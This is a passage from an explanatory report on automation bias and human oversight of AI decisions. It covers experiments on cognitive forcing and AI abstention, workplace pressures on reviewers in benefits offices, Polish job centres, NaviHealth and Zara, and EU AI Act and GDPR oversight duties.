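This fits the maze experiments, in which a highlighted path helped only on large mazes. But Vasconcelos and colleagues paired every correct suggestion with an accurate explanation, so that faulty explanations would not affect their results. A language model can give bad reasons for a right answer, and a careful reader who notices them may then override an output she should have accepted.

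### Answering first, waiting or asking

Other designs intervene before people see the AI's output, to make them think before they can accept it. Researchers call this *cognitive forcing*. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions with 199 people. People either gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, had to wait for the advice, or saw it only if they asked. These designs made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong than showing the advice and a simple explanation straight away.

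Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The designs also helped people more if they enjoyed effortful thought. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, such people already followed fewer wrong answers than others, so cognitive forcing may be least helpful to the people who need it most. Tao and colleagues have a similar worry about students who lack the knowledge to judge a suggestion. A pause gives people a chance to use what they know, but those who don't know that a theory is fictitious may still believe it afterwards.

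Later experiments give reasons to expect less from two of the three versions, having to ask for advice and having to wait. Asking is a weak safeguard if people nearly always ask and then believe the reply. In most of Marcoccia and colleagues' film-question experiments, participants had to ask the AI for its answer, and they still almost stopped saying "I don't know". A wait gives people time, but they may not use it to think. Shaw and Nave's participants followed wrong answers about as often with no time limit as with 30 seconds per puzzle, so lack of time was probably not their main problem.

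Having people answer before they see the AI's advice does more, because it gives them something to compare with the AI's answer. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of earlier experiments, reports that doing the task first can prepare people for the AI's explanation, but that they may also anchor on their own answer and engage less with the AI. Anchoring may be why participants in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment mostly kept their first answers, whether the AI was right or wrong, though the experiment had no group that saw the advice from the start.

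In Kunar's experiments with cancer-marking software, people did better when they searched the image before seeing the software's marks. One likely reason is that they looked at the whole image, including places the software had left unmarked. Giving a first answer should help most in tasks like this, where seeing the output early would cut the search short, and less when people have little information and will only defend a guess.

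### Giving advice less often

When people must answer before seeing an AI's advice, confident people may keep their first answer even when the advice is right. An AI might keep their attention by advising them on fewer cases. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 455 online participants, who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each decision had two good options and two or three clearly worse ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had been right.

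For half of the experiment's design, the AI advised on everything. In the other version, participants learned that it would advise only when its input was likely to help, and on two of the first six decisions it displayed "No advice available". The researchers chose those two decisions at random, so the remaining advice was no better than before. On the last two decisions, everyone received a recommendation for a good option that they had not chosen. The figures below show how often they switched to it:

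| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves as experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant, but the fall among non-experts was small enough to be due to chance. How much people thought they knew predicted how they responded to the withheld advice, but the accuracy of their first answers did not.

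Withholding some advice seems to have kept the self-rated experts willing to accept the rest. Wolczynski and colleagues looked at cases in which these participants' first answers were wrong. Early on, participants in both versions took the AI's advice in about 60% of these cases. Later, the rate fell to 41% among those who always received advice and rose slightly, to 67%, among those who had some withheld. The samples are small, and the drop on its own was just short of statistical significance. Doctors who receive too many drug alerts similarly start to ignore them, but here the drop took about fifteen minutes and all the advice was sound.

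The researchers attribute the effect to mental effort. Self-rated experts reported less effort when the AI withheld some advice, averaging 2.1 on a five-point scale compared with 2.6. But the researchers estimate that lower effort accounts for only 2.3 of the about 15 percentage points' difference in acceptance. Irritation might explain some of the rest. Where one version withheld two recommendations, the other told people to choose the alternative good option, which sometimes meant contradicting a good first answer. The researchers found no sign that these contradictions put the experts off, but with a total of 115 experts, they could have missed a modest effect.

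Because the AI's advice was always good, the experiment doesn't show how people respond to wrong advice. A professional who stays receptive to advice may also accept more bad advice. No one in the experiment had to answer to a boss or a court, so it also doesn't test McLaughlin and Spiess's argument that withholding a recommendation can free people from fear of blame.

A real system would be designed to withhold the advice most likely to be wrong, which removes some errors before anyone can accept them. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and withholds 20 of its answers, 6 of them wrong. Only 4 of the 80 answers it still gives are wrong. But 14 of the withheld answers were right, so a person who would otherwise follow every answer gains only if she gets at least 15 of those 20 cases right on her own. Those cases are probably hard for her too. A system that withholds advice whenever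 its confidence is low, regardless of how well its users would do alone, may make their decisions less accurate.

The table compares the remedies by their effect on right and wrong outputs and by what they cost in time.

| Remedy | Right outputs | Wrong outputs | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate decision on each suggestion | Effect unknown | Effect unknown; about as many people accept everything | A click per suggestion |
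| Written reason for accepting or rejecting | No fall in acceptance (81% without reasons, 86% with) | Accepted less often (65% without, 41% with) | About 22 seconds per suggestion |
| First answer before seeing advice | People may cling to their own wrong answers | Usually accepted less often | The time needed to work out an answer |
| Wait before advice appears | Effect unclear | Accepted less often in the 2021 experiment | The length of the wait |
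| Advice only on request | Lost if people don't ask | Accepted less often in 2021, but people who ask may still believe them | A moment to ask |
| Persuasive written rationale | Accepted more often in some experiments | Accepted more often in some experiments | Reading time |
| Explanation with new information that people can check | Accuracy can improve overall | Accepted less often on large mazes | Little, if checking is easy |
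| Withholding some advice | Self-rated experts accept more of the rest; others may accept less | Not tested | Less advice to read, but more cases to decide alone |

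## How do an organisation's procedures steer staff towards one response?

Requiring a reason, adding a delay or showing an explanation affects one decision at a time. An organisation also decides how many cases each person gets in a day, what happens to cases nobody reaches, who must sign off an override and who is held responsible for a mistake. These rules can make one response much easier than another before anyone looks at a case.

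### Two hundred cases in a day

A reviewer at a benefits office has 480 minutes to go through 200 applications that an AI has already assessed. She spends 2 minutes reading each one, which leaves 80 minutes. Accepting an assessment takes one click, but overriding it requires a 10-minute form, so she can override at most 8. If 20 of the AI's assessments are wrong, at least 12 will pass, however good her judgment is.

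Training her to spot more errors would not help, because she can override only 8 assessments whether she recognises 12 of the 20 wrong ones or 16. Her manager sees that she accepted at least 96% of the assessments and may conclude that the AI is better than it is.

She could make time for 20 forms by reading each application in 84 seconds instead of 120, but she would probably miss more errors.

Cutting the form to 5 minutes would leave time for 16 overrides, so as few as 4 wrong assessments might pass. The office could also ask for brief reasons on a random sample of acceptances, so that accepting sometimes takes effort. But if it asked for a one-minute reason on one acceptance in ten and changed nothing else, the problem would get worse, because the reasons would take about 19 minutes and leave time for only 6 of the long forms.

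| Rule | Most overrides that fit in the day | Fewest wrong assessments that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10-minute form for each override | 8 | 12 |
| 5-minute form for each override | 16 | 4 |
| 10-minute form, plus one-minute reasons for 10% of acceptances | 6 | 14 |
| 5-minute form, plus one-minute reasons for 10% of acceptances | 12 | 8 |
| One-minute reasons for every override and for 10% of acceptances | 66 | 0 |

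Under the last rule, a reviewer who overrides all 20 wrong assessments spends 38 minutes on reasons and has 42 minutes left. The office would lose whatever detail the long form recorded, which an applicant might need in an appeal. The office could still ask for that detail if somebody contests the decision.

A long override form also limits the damage from a reviewer who cannot tell right assessments from wrong ones. An office should therefore check whether its staff's overrides are usually right before making overriding easier.

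### When nobody acts, and when two people must

Suppose the reviewer falls behind and has 40 applications left at the end of the day. If the AI's assessments take effect at midnight unless someone objects, all 40 take effect, and about 4 of them are wrong. The record may show that 40 assessments were accepted, although nobody made a decision on any of them. If no assessment takes effect without her signature, 40 applicants have to wait, and she has a reason to sign the next batch without reading it.

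The better default depends on whether a delay or an unreviewed error does more harm. For someone who already receives a benefit, the office could keep paying until a person has read the file. This protects the claimant from such an error, but the office may pay some people who no longer qualify.

Requiring a second signature on overrides limits them much as a longer form does, except that the limit depends on someone else's time. A supervisor who has half an hour a day for overrides and needs 6 minutes for each can approve at most 5, even if the reviewer has no form to fill in. The supervisor may also be reluctant to approve an override, because he would then share responsibility for departing from what the AI proposed. If he refuses, the office follows the proposal and he probably won't have to explain himself. Such a rule doesn't stop overrides altogether, as the call workers in Allegheny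 County showed.

### Six changed profiles in a thousand

Poland's job centres combined several of these pressures. From 2014 to 2019, they used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and human rights. Staff interviewed each person at a computer, and the software gave each piece of information a score from 0 to 8. The total determined the person's profile, which determined what help they could apply for.

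Jędrzej Niklas reports in an article for HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, that 2% of the unemployed were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. People in profile III could not enter most employment programmes, and *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that nobody could appeal against their profile.

Officially, the tool's profile of an unemployed person was only advice, and the clerk made the final decision. In 2015, Niklas and two colleagues reported that clerks had accepted the profile in 99.4% of cases. According to HIIG, the rules made a profile hard to change. A clerk who accepted a wrong profile was also unlikely to hear about the mistake, because the unemployed person had no right of appeal.

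Clerks could have accepted 99.4% of the software's results without agreeing with them. They may also have changed some of those results, because they typed in the answers that produced them. One question, about the main obstacle to finding work, had 22 possible answers. A clerk who disliked a profile could have chosen a different answer, and the record would still have shown an acceptance. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* also reports that the computer's result was decisive in some offices and only one consideration in others.

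Staff who kept the computed profile were not necessarily following the law either. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) traces discrepancies between the legislation and the algorithm that was supposed to apply it. After criticism from campaigners, judges and a human rights watchdog, the government decided to scrap the system by December 2019.

### Keeping within 1% of a prediction

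An organisation can put more direct pressure on staff by measuring how often, or how far, they depart from an algorithm. NaviHealth, part of the US insurer UnitedHealth, used software called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need nursing-home care after leaving hospital. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run under the government's health programme for older people.

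In 2023, the health news outlet STAT obtained internal documents about how NaviHealth managed its staff. According to an Ars Technica article in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, case managers had to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the predicted number of days in 2022. The limit fell to 1% in 2023, and staff who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal. A former employee named Lynch told STAT that NaviHealth fired her for missing the target and for falling behind with her paperwork.

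STAT reporters Ross and Herman describe a patient, Walter, whose predicted stay was 16.6 days. Three percent of that is about 12 hours and 1% is about 4 hours, so a case manager who had to meet the target for every patient would have almost no discretion. However, *Denied by AI*, STAT's summary of its investigation for the Online Journalism Awards, calls the 1% an "overall target", which suggests a total or an average. Across 50 patients like Walter, 1% would be 8.3 days. If one of them needed ten more days than predicted, the case manager would miss the target unless other patients left earlier than predicted.

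After patients' families sued in November 2023, UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that the lawsuit had no merit and that it did not use the nH Predict algorithm for coverage decisions, which it based on government criteria and the terms of each plan. In KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, a NaviHealth spokesman says that the predictions "are estimates only" and help patients and nursing homes plan for discharge.

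Despite this denial, a prediction that is absent from the official criteria can still influence when care ends if the people managing the stay could lose their jobs for departing from it. Two days before payment was denied in Walter's case, a NaviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day prediction when arguing that she no longer met the criteria. But that is one case, and her insurer was a different company that had hired NaviHealth.

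The *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the defendants used the model to end or deny coverage without properly considering patients' medical needs. The complaint cites STAT's reporting, so the two sources are not fully independent.

A target like this can also make an algorithm look more accurate than it is. If a patient's coverage ends on the predicted day, she may go home then because she cannot afford to stay. The prediction will look correct in the record, even if she needed another week of care.

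### What Zara's managers saw on their screens

Zara, the Spanish fashion retailer, also wanted managers to follow an algorithm more closely, but it let them override the algorithm and changed the information on their screens. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) covers seven of Zara's clearance sales from 2010 to 2013.

Zara's sales last about 10 to 12 weeks, and one manager per country decides each week which prices to cut. The software recommended the prices with the highest predicted revenue. In a 2008 pilot, it raised revenue from the sales by 5.8%. Managers' pay also rose with revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations voluntarily.

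In the winter sale of 2010, managers accepted 61.0% of the software's recommended prices in countries where Zara owned the stores, and 46.4% in countries where another company ran them as franchises. When they overrode the software, both groups more often set a lower price than a higher one.

Before they had the software, managers tended to cut a price if the stock would not sell out before the sale ended. Their screens still prominently displayed the predicted sell-out date. Managers were about 1 percentage point more likely to override the recommendation for each extra week the stock was predicted to last. But leaving some items unsold can bring in more money than cutting the price of all of them.

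A heavier workload did not make all managers more likely to accept recommendations. Managers set prices for groups of items within each type of clothing. For each additional group, managers of Zara's own stores were 2.6 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation. Franchise managers were 1.5 percentage points less likely to do so, though the evidence for this effect is weaker.

At Zara, overriding could save managers work. Once two groups of items reached the same price, company rules required them to share every later price cut. A manager who lowered one group's price to match another's therefore had one fewer decision to make each week for the rest of the sale. Time pressure could favour such an override, whereas in the benefits office it favours acceptance because overriding takes longer.

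In 2011, Zara started showing managers their revenue from the sale as a share of what the initial stock would have brought in at full price. This had no clear effect on how often they accepted recommendations. In 2012, Zara also showed each manager their figure for the same week of the previous year. Acceptance among franchise managers then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own stores.

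Zara changed every manager's screen at the same time, so the managers of its own stores are an imperfect comparison group. Acceptance rose most, by 15 points, among the franchise managers who had accepted the fewest recommendations, and fell by almost 5 points among those who had accepted the most. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because people with an unusually high or low rate in one season tend to be closer to average in the next. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca report that revenue performance also improved between 2010 and 2013, but other things may have changed in those three years.

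Whatever the size of these effects, Zara's approach has the advantage that managers are judged by revenue, so they benefit from overriding a bad recommendation. A case manager judged by how closely she keeps to a prediction is penalised for overriding it, even if it was wrong.

### Who takes the blame?

Staff also consider what will happen to them if a decision goes wrong. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a complex automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over it. Elish calls the operator a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame and so protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash and protects the driver.

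One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and the reactor lost cooling water. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically, and over a third of the uranium core melted. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, but newspapers attributed the accident mainly to human error.

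Another example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she appeared to be looking down shortly before the crash. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in safety features, which might have braked in time, were off because Uber's system was driving. Early on, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault but didn't rule out charges against the safety driver.

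The nuclear operators took the blame for overriding an automated system, and the safety driver for failing to override one. Elish's argument is only about how people assign blame after an accident, but it is plausible to infer that staff will try to avoid blame, since people may follow advice they doubt when deviating from it has drawbacks for them. A reviewer who expects blame mainly for interfering may accept outputs that look wrong to her, while one who expects blame mainly for missing a danger may override reassuring outputs and order unnecessary tests.

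If she expects blame either way, she may look for protection instead of evidence. For example, she might ask a colleague to agree with the AI's output so that two names appear on the decision. This confirmation-seeking makes the decision easier to defend without making it more likely to be right.

People sometimes blame the machine or its manufacturer rather than the operator. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused massive overdoses. Patients and their families sued the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this happened because the technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned, and because the accidents became widely known only after months of investigation had identified the manufacturer's fault. She chose well-known accidents to illustrate her idea, so her examples don't show how often operators are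 blamed unfairly.

Still, the Therac-25 case suggests what an organisation should record. In the benefits office, at least 12 wrong assessments pass because of the time limit and the form, but the reviewer's name is on each decision. If the office also records how many cases she had, how long each form took and what information the AI showed her, an investigator can see that she could not have corrected every wrong assessment.

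### Which cases should reach a person?

An organisation can also let the AI decide some cases and send only the rest to staff. Suppose the benefits AI is confident about 120 of its 200 assessments, of which 6 are wrong, and uncertain about the other 80, of which 14 are wrong. If the reviewer handles only the uncertain cases, she reads them in 160 minutes and has time for 32 of the 10-minute forms. She could then correct all 14 errors, so only 6 of the 20 wrong assessments would have to pass, compared with 12 before, but nobody would read the other 120 applications.

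Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky developed a method for dividing cases in this way and tested it on fact-checking (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025, revised August 2026). Online participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. They could look things up and earned a 35-cent bonus for each correct answer. The AI, GPT-4o without internet access, gave a probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for instance, about 70% of the statements rated 70% were true.

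The method compares two figures. If the AI puts the probability that a statement is true at x, an automatic decision will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. V(x) is the probability that a person who sees the AI's rating gets the answer right. Automation is more accurate when:

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

At an AI rating of 50%, an automatic decision is right half the time, while people were right 62% of the time, so people should decide. When people saw a rating of 81%, they were right about 78% of the time and would have done better to copy the AI. From a first experiment with 1,501 people, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that people should decide cases rated between 33% and 69%, and that the AI should decide the rest.

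They then tested several arrangements on about 2,000 new participants:

| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's rating | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's rating | 72.3% |
| People, with one of three coarse ratings | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident; people otherwise, without its rating | 74.7% |
| AI when confident; people otherwise, with its rating | 74.9% |

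Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked better than giving them all to either one. Once the AI had taken the cases it was confident about, showing people its rating on the rest made no clear difference, which is unsurprising because a rating near 50% contains little information. People also spent less time when the cases were divided, averaging about 20 seconds per statement (including the automated ones), compared with 45 seconds when they decided everything with the AI's help.

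In this experiment, organisations that need a person to make every decision, for legal or other reasons, would have done better to show the AI's ratings than to hide them. A coarse rating, like a red, yellow or green light, worked as well as a precise one. However, nobody in the experiment faced blame for overriding the AI, and people who do might respond differently.

Participants gave the AI's confident ratings too little weight, mainly because they were too sure of their own information. In the first experiment, 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting participants' underweighting of the AI would have added only 0.1. An earlier study, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, found that professional radiologists undervalued the AI but were not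 overconfident in themselves. Training that helps one group may therefore do little for the other.

People also made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a probability of 100% than when the AI gave it 50%. The reduced effort lowered the quality of their own information only modestly, mostly on statements that the AI rated as very likely false.

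A better AI leaves less for people to contribute. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of using GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web search. Sol alone classified 86.4% of a sample of statements correctly, and the best division of work between people and Sol would raise this only to 86.7%. People would still receive 13.9% of the statements under that division, compared with 45.5% with GPT-4o, but they would do only slightly better than Sol on most of them. If people instead made every decision with Sol's rating in front of them, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

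The researchers did not test Sol with new participants, so their estimates assume that people would respond to its ratings as they did to GPT-4o's. Some of Sol's recorded mistakes were errors in the answer key. The researchers checked 20 of the mistakes by hand and found that 12 of the statements had a wrong or ambiguous label.

Professionals may add more than these participants did. For example, a benefits officer may know that an applicant's employer has just closed. If the AI's data doesn't include this, it may reject the application with high confidence, and under automatic routing the officer will never see the case.

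Routing also depends on the AI's probabilities remaining accurate. If the economy changes and the AI becomes overconfident, more of its mistakes will be among the decisions that nobody reads. The office can watch for this by checking a random sample of the automated cases. The reviewer would have 180 minutes left after reading the 80 uncertain cases and filling in 14 override forms, and reading 12 of the 120 automated cases would take her 24 minutes.

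## Does a legal duty of human oversight secure independent judgment?

The law may require a person to be involved in the easy cases that an organisation wants to send straight to an AI. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. Both laws are much clearer about the need for a person than about what that person has to do.

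### Oversight as a design requirement

Article 14 of the AI Act mainly concerns how a provider, usually the company that develops a system, designs it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system to users in a form that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its limits and notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret outputs correctly, stop the system safely, and "disregard, override or reverse" an output.

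A provider of hiring software could meet the last requirement by including a button that reverses a rejection. The article does not require a recruiter to form her own view of a candidate before seeing the software's, or to give a reason for leaving the rejection in place.

The requirement about automation bias concerns awareness, which may not change behaviour. The students in Skitka's flight simulations knew that their aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong directives. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, adds that the requirement is difficult to enforce. An inspector can check that a warning appeared on the screen, but not whether a tired reviewer was thinking about it. The analysis also argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, deals poorly with design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can't control how many cases a customer gives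 its staff each day.

### Two people to accept, one to reject

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a station camera against a watch list. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Because either person can block action by not confirming the match, accepting the output is harder than rejecting it, which is the reverse of the situation under Kentucky's bail law.

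The benefit of a second person depends on how separate the two checks are. Suppose each person lets through 30% of wrong matches. If their errors are independent, both will let through a wrong match 9% of the time. If they both misjudge the same resemblances, the figure could be as high as 30%. Someone who knows that a colleague has confirmed the match may also look for support for it instead of testing it. The article requires separate verification but doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first person's answer.

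The two-person rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are some of the most obvious uses of the technology, so the exception could remove much of the rule's protection.

### What the organisation must provide

The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system its deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A benefits reviewer who has 200 cases and time to override only 8 arguably lacks that support. But the article sets no minimum time per case, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures.

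Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the logs record when staff opened and accepted each output, they could show which outputs were accepted within two seconds. However, Article 26 doesn't require deployers to look for such quick acceptances or check whether overrides were right. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies point to an organisational chart and assume that documenting oversight is enough. A chart can show who has the authority to override an AI, but not whether they have time to use that authority or use it well.

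### Why these duties do not apply yet

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to many systems in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before then. It cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for job screening or credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
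| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that starts using a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could keep using it for years without having to comply with Article 26. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

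The 2026 law also weakened a more general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI had sufficient "AI literacy", but now they have to take measures to support its development. The separate requirement for competent overseers of high-risk systems remains in the amended text, which is reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

### When a credit score is itself a decision

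The GDPR already applies to many of these systems. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that provides safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

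SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that Article 22 didn't apply to it because it only calculated scores and its customers made the decisions. The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The agency told OQ her score and outlined its methods, but said that the factors it used and their weights were trade secrets. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the EU's highest court whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

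In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling. The Court also relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when a consumer's score was too low, and concluded that a score with such a determining role significantly affects the applicant.

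The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind it. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to give OQ this information, and the bank couldn't have done so because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

The judgment did not ban credit scores. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the Wiesbaden court still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. Without a valid exception, the scoring at issue is unlawful even if nobody objects to it.

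### How closely do lenders follow the score?

The judgment makes it legally relevant how often and in what way people accept an output. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks' behaviour. The same score could therefore be a decision at a bank that nearly always follows it, but only a piece of information at a bank that weighs it against other evidence. The agency that produces the score may not know how a bank uses it.

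The Court gave no percentage above which a score has a determining role, and the overall rate at which decisions match scores could be misleading. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications, 200 of them from applicants whose scores are too low. It refuses 196 of those 200, and also 300 of the other 800, for example because their income is too small for the loan. The bank's decisions match the scores in 696 cases, or about 70%, which may look like independent judgment. But it refuses 98% of applicants with low scores, and that is the relevant rate because the finding in the SCHUFA case was about applicants like these.

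Even that figure doesn't show whether the loan officers read the files or only looked at the scores. The bank could find out by having them assess a sample of files before they see the scores. The court didn't say whether this evidence would change the legal result.

A bank that wanted to look less dependent on the score could also approve 20 of the 200 low-scoring applicants at random. Its refusal rate would fall to 90%, but nobody would have exercised any judgment, and some of those loans would probably fail.

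The SCHUFA judgment concerned a company that sold scores to other companies. It leaves open whether a decision is "solely" automated when the same organisation runs the software and makes the decision, and its clerks can change the result but almost never do. This was the case in Poland's job centres, where a single public service did both and clerks accepted 99.4% of the computed profiles.

### A power, evidence or reasons

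Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making seems to demand more of people than Article 14 does. For high-impact decisions, the version current in 2021 states that "the final decision must be made by a human", as quoted in Green's (2021) survey of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. This clause requires a person to make the decision, not just to be able to intervene, as Article 14 does. But an official could meet this requirement by signing every recommendation without reading it.

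The table compares what the rules require.

| Rule | Power to override | Evidence that people use it well | Reasons for accepting or overriding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes | No | No |
| AI Act, two-person rule | Yes, either person can block a match | No, though both must verify the match | No written reasons, but accepting takes two people |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Yes, overseers need authority | Competence and training, but no test of their decisions | No |
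| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, a right to human intervention in some automated decisions | No, though actual reliance can determine whether the article applies | No, though people can contest some decisions |
| Canada's 2021 clause | Yes, a person makes the final decision | No | No |

The last column is mostly empty because these rules rarely deal with reasons. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, distinguish an explanation, which describes how someone reached a decision, from a justification, which gives reasons meant to make the decision acceptable. A bank that tells an applicant that two missed payments lowered her score has explained its refusal. To justify it, the bank would have to show why two missed payments are a good enough reason to refuse the loan. Tajouri and colleagues find no explicit requirement for justification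 in either the GDPR or the AI Act.

None of the rules in the table requires reviewers to write down their reasons both when they accept an output and when they reject one, a requirement that seemed to help the students in Tao and colleagues' experiment. Other rules may still require reasons. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems, including the AI's role. But they receive it after the decision and only if they ask, so it doesn't make a reviewer think before accepting an output.

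### Can people do what the rules expect?

Green argues that oversight policies rest on the unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and he thinks the evidence suggests they can't. If so, the policies do harm as well as failing to help, because they make faulty or controversial algorithms seem safe enough for governments to adopt. They also let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the damage. An agency can blame an official who had the power to override a bad output and didn't, as Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone would predict.

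Green has made a similar point about private companies. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he says the people who oversee algorithms such as Gmail's spam protection are "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review.

Much of the evidence on automation bias and overrides, including the study of bail judges, supports Green. But the word "unable" is too strong, because people did better in some experiments when they received rewards and feedback, or when they searched an image before seeing the software's marks. People often fail at oversight under the conditions organisations set, and a law could regulate some of those conditions.

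Defenders of human review can also point to cases where it worked. In a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which Green discusses, call workers at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline were less likely to follow miscalculated scores. Noticing malfunctions is one of an overseer's tasks under Article 14, but it differs from catching the ordinary errors of a working system.

Binns, whom Green also discusses, defends human judgment as a matter of individual justice, or deciding each case on its own merits. An algorithm assesses an applicant using patterns in other people's cases, and may be unable to take account of a fact that its designers did not anticipate. Binns's argument can hold even if people are no more accurate than algorithms on average, but only if they consider the individual, and a reviewer who accepts outputs out of habit doesn't do that.

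The right to contest a decision under Article 22 may serve individual justice better than routine review. An applicant who contests a refusal can give the reviewer information the system didn't have, for instance that a missed payment was the bank's mistake. But this right helps only people who know about it and have the time and confidence to use it, and the reviewer could still defer to the score.

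Green proposes moving the main responsibility from the individual overseer to the institution. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show that empirical evidence supports its plans for human oversight. The public would then review the agency's case through a democratic process, and the agency could not go ahead without approval.

An agency could produce such evidence by testing its own staff on old cases with known answers. Suppose it gives them 500 yes-or-no cases in which the algorithm is right 450 times and wrong 50 times. They override 15 of the 50 wrong outputs (30%) and 27 of the 450 right ones (6%). They can tell right outputs from wrong ones to some extent, since they override wrong outputs at five times the rate. But they correct 15 errors and introduce 27, so accuracy falls from 90% to 87.6%. The agency would then have to change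 how its staff review cases, for example by sending each proposed override to someone with more time, or find another reason to keep the review, such as individual justice.

This proposal would fill the gap in the table's third column, and it would require the agency to give reasons for relying on the algorithm before any official has to give reasons for overriding it. But staff may take more care in a test than in an ordinary week, and the results could go out of date when the vendor updates the algorithm or the caseload doubles. Green designed the proposal for governments, so it would not cover a bank that buys credit scores. Public approval also does not guarantee quality, because voters and their representatives may find the promise of a human in the loop as reassuring as officials do.

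## Does working with AI change how people judge without it?

The AI Act will require organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, but people who work with a system every day may lose that competence. The drop in "I don't know" answers and the rise in confidence described earlier occurred while people had access to the AI. Other research examines what people can do when it is turned off.

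A radiologist who has read scans with software for years could get worse at reading them alone, which researchers call *deskilling*. A trainee who has always had the software might never learn to read scans without it. Either could also pick up the software's errors, such as judging a harmless kind of scar to be suspicious. Practice may restore a lost skill, but it won't correct a bias the radiologist doesn't know she has.

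### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

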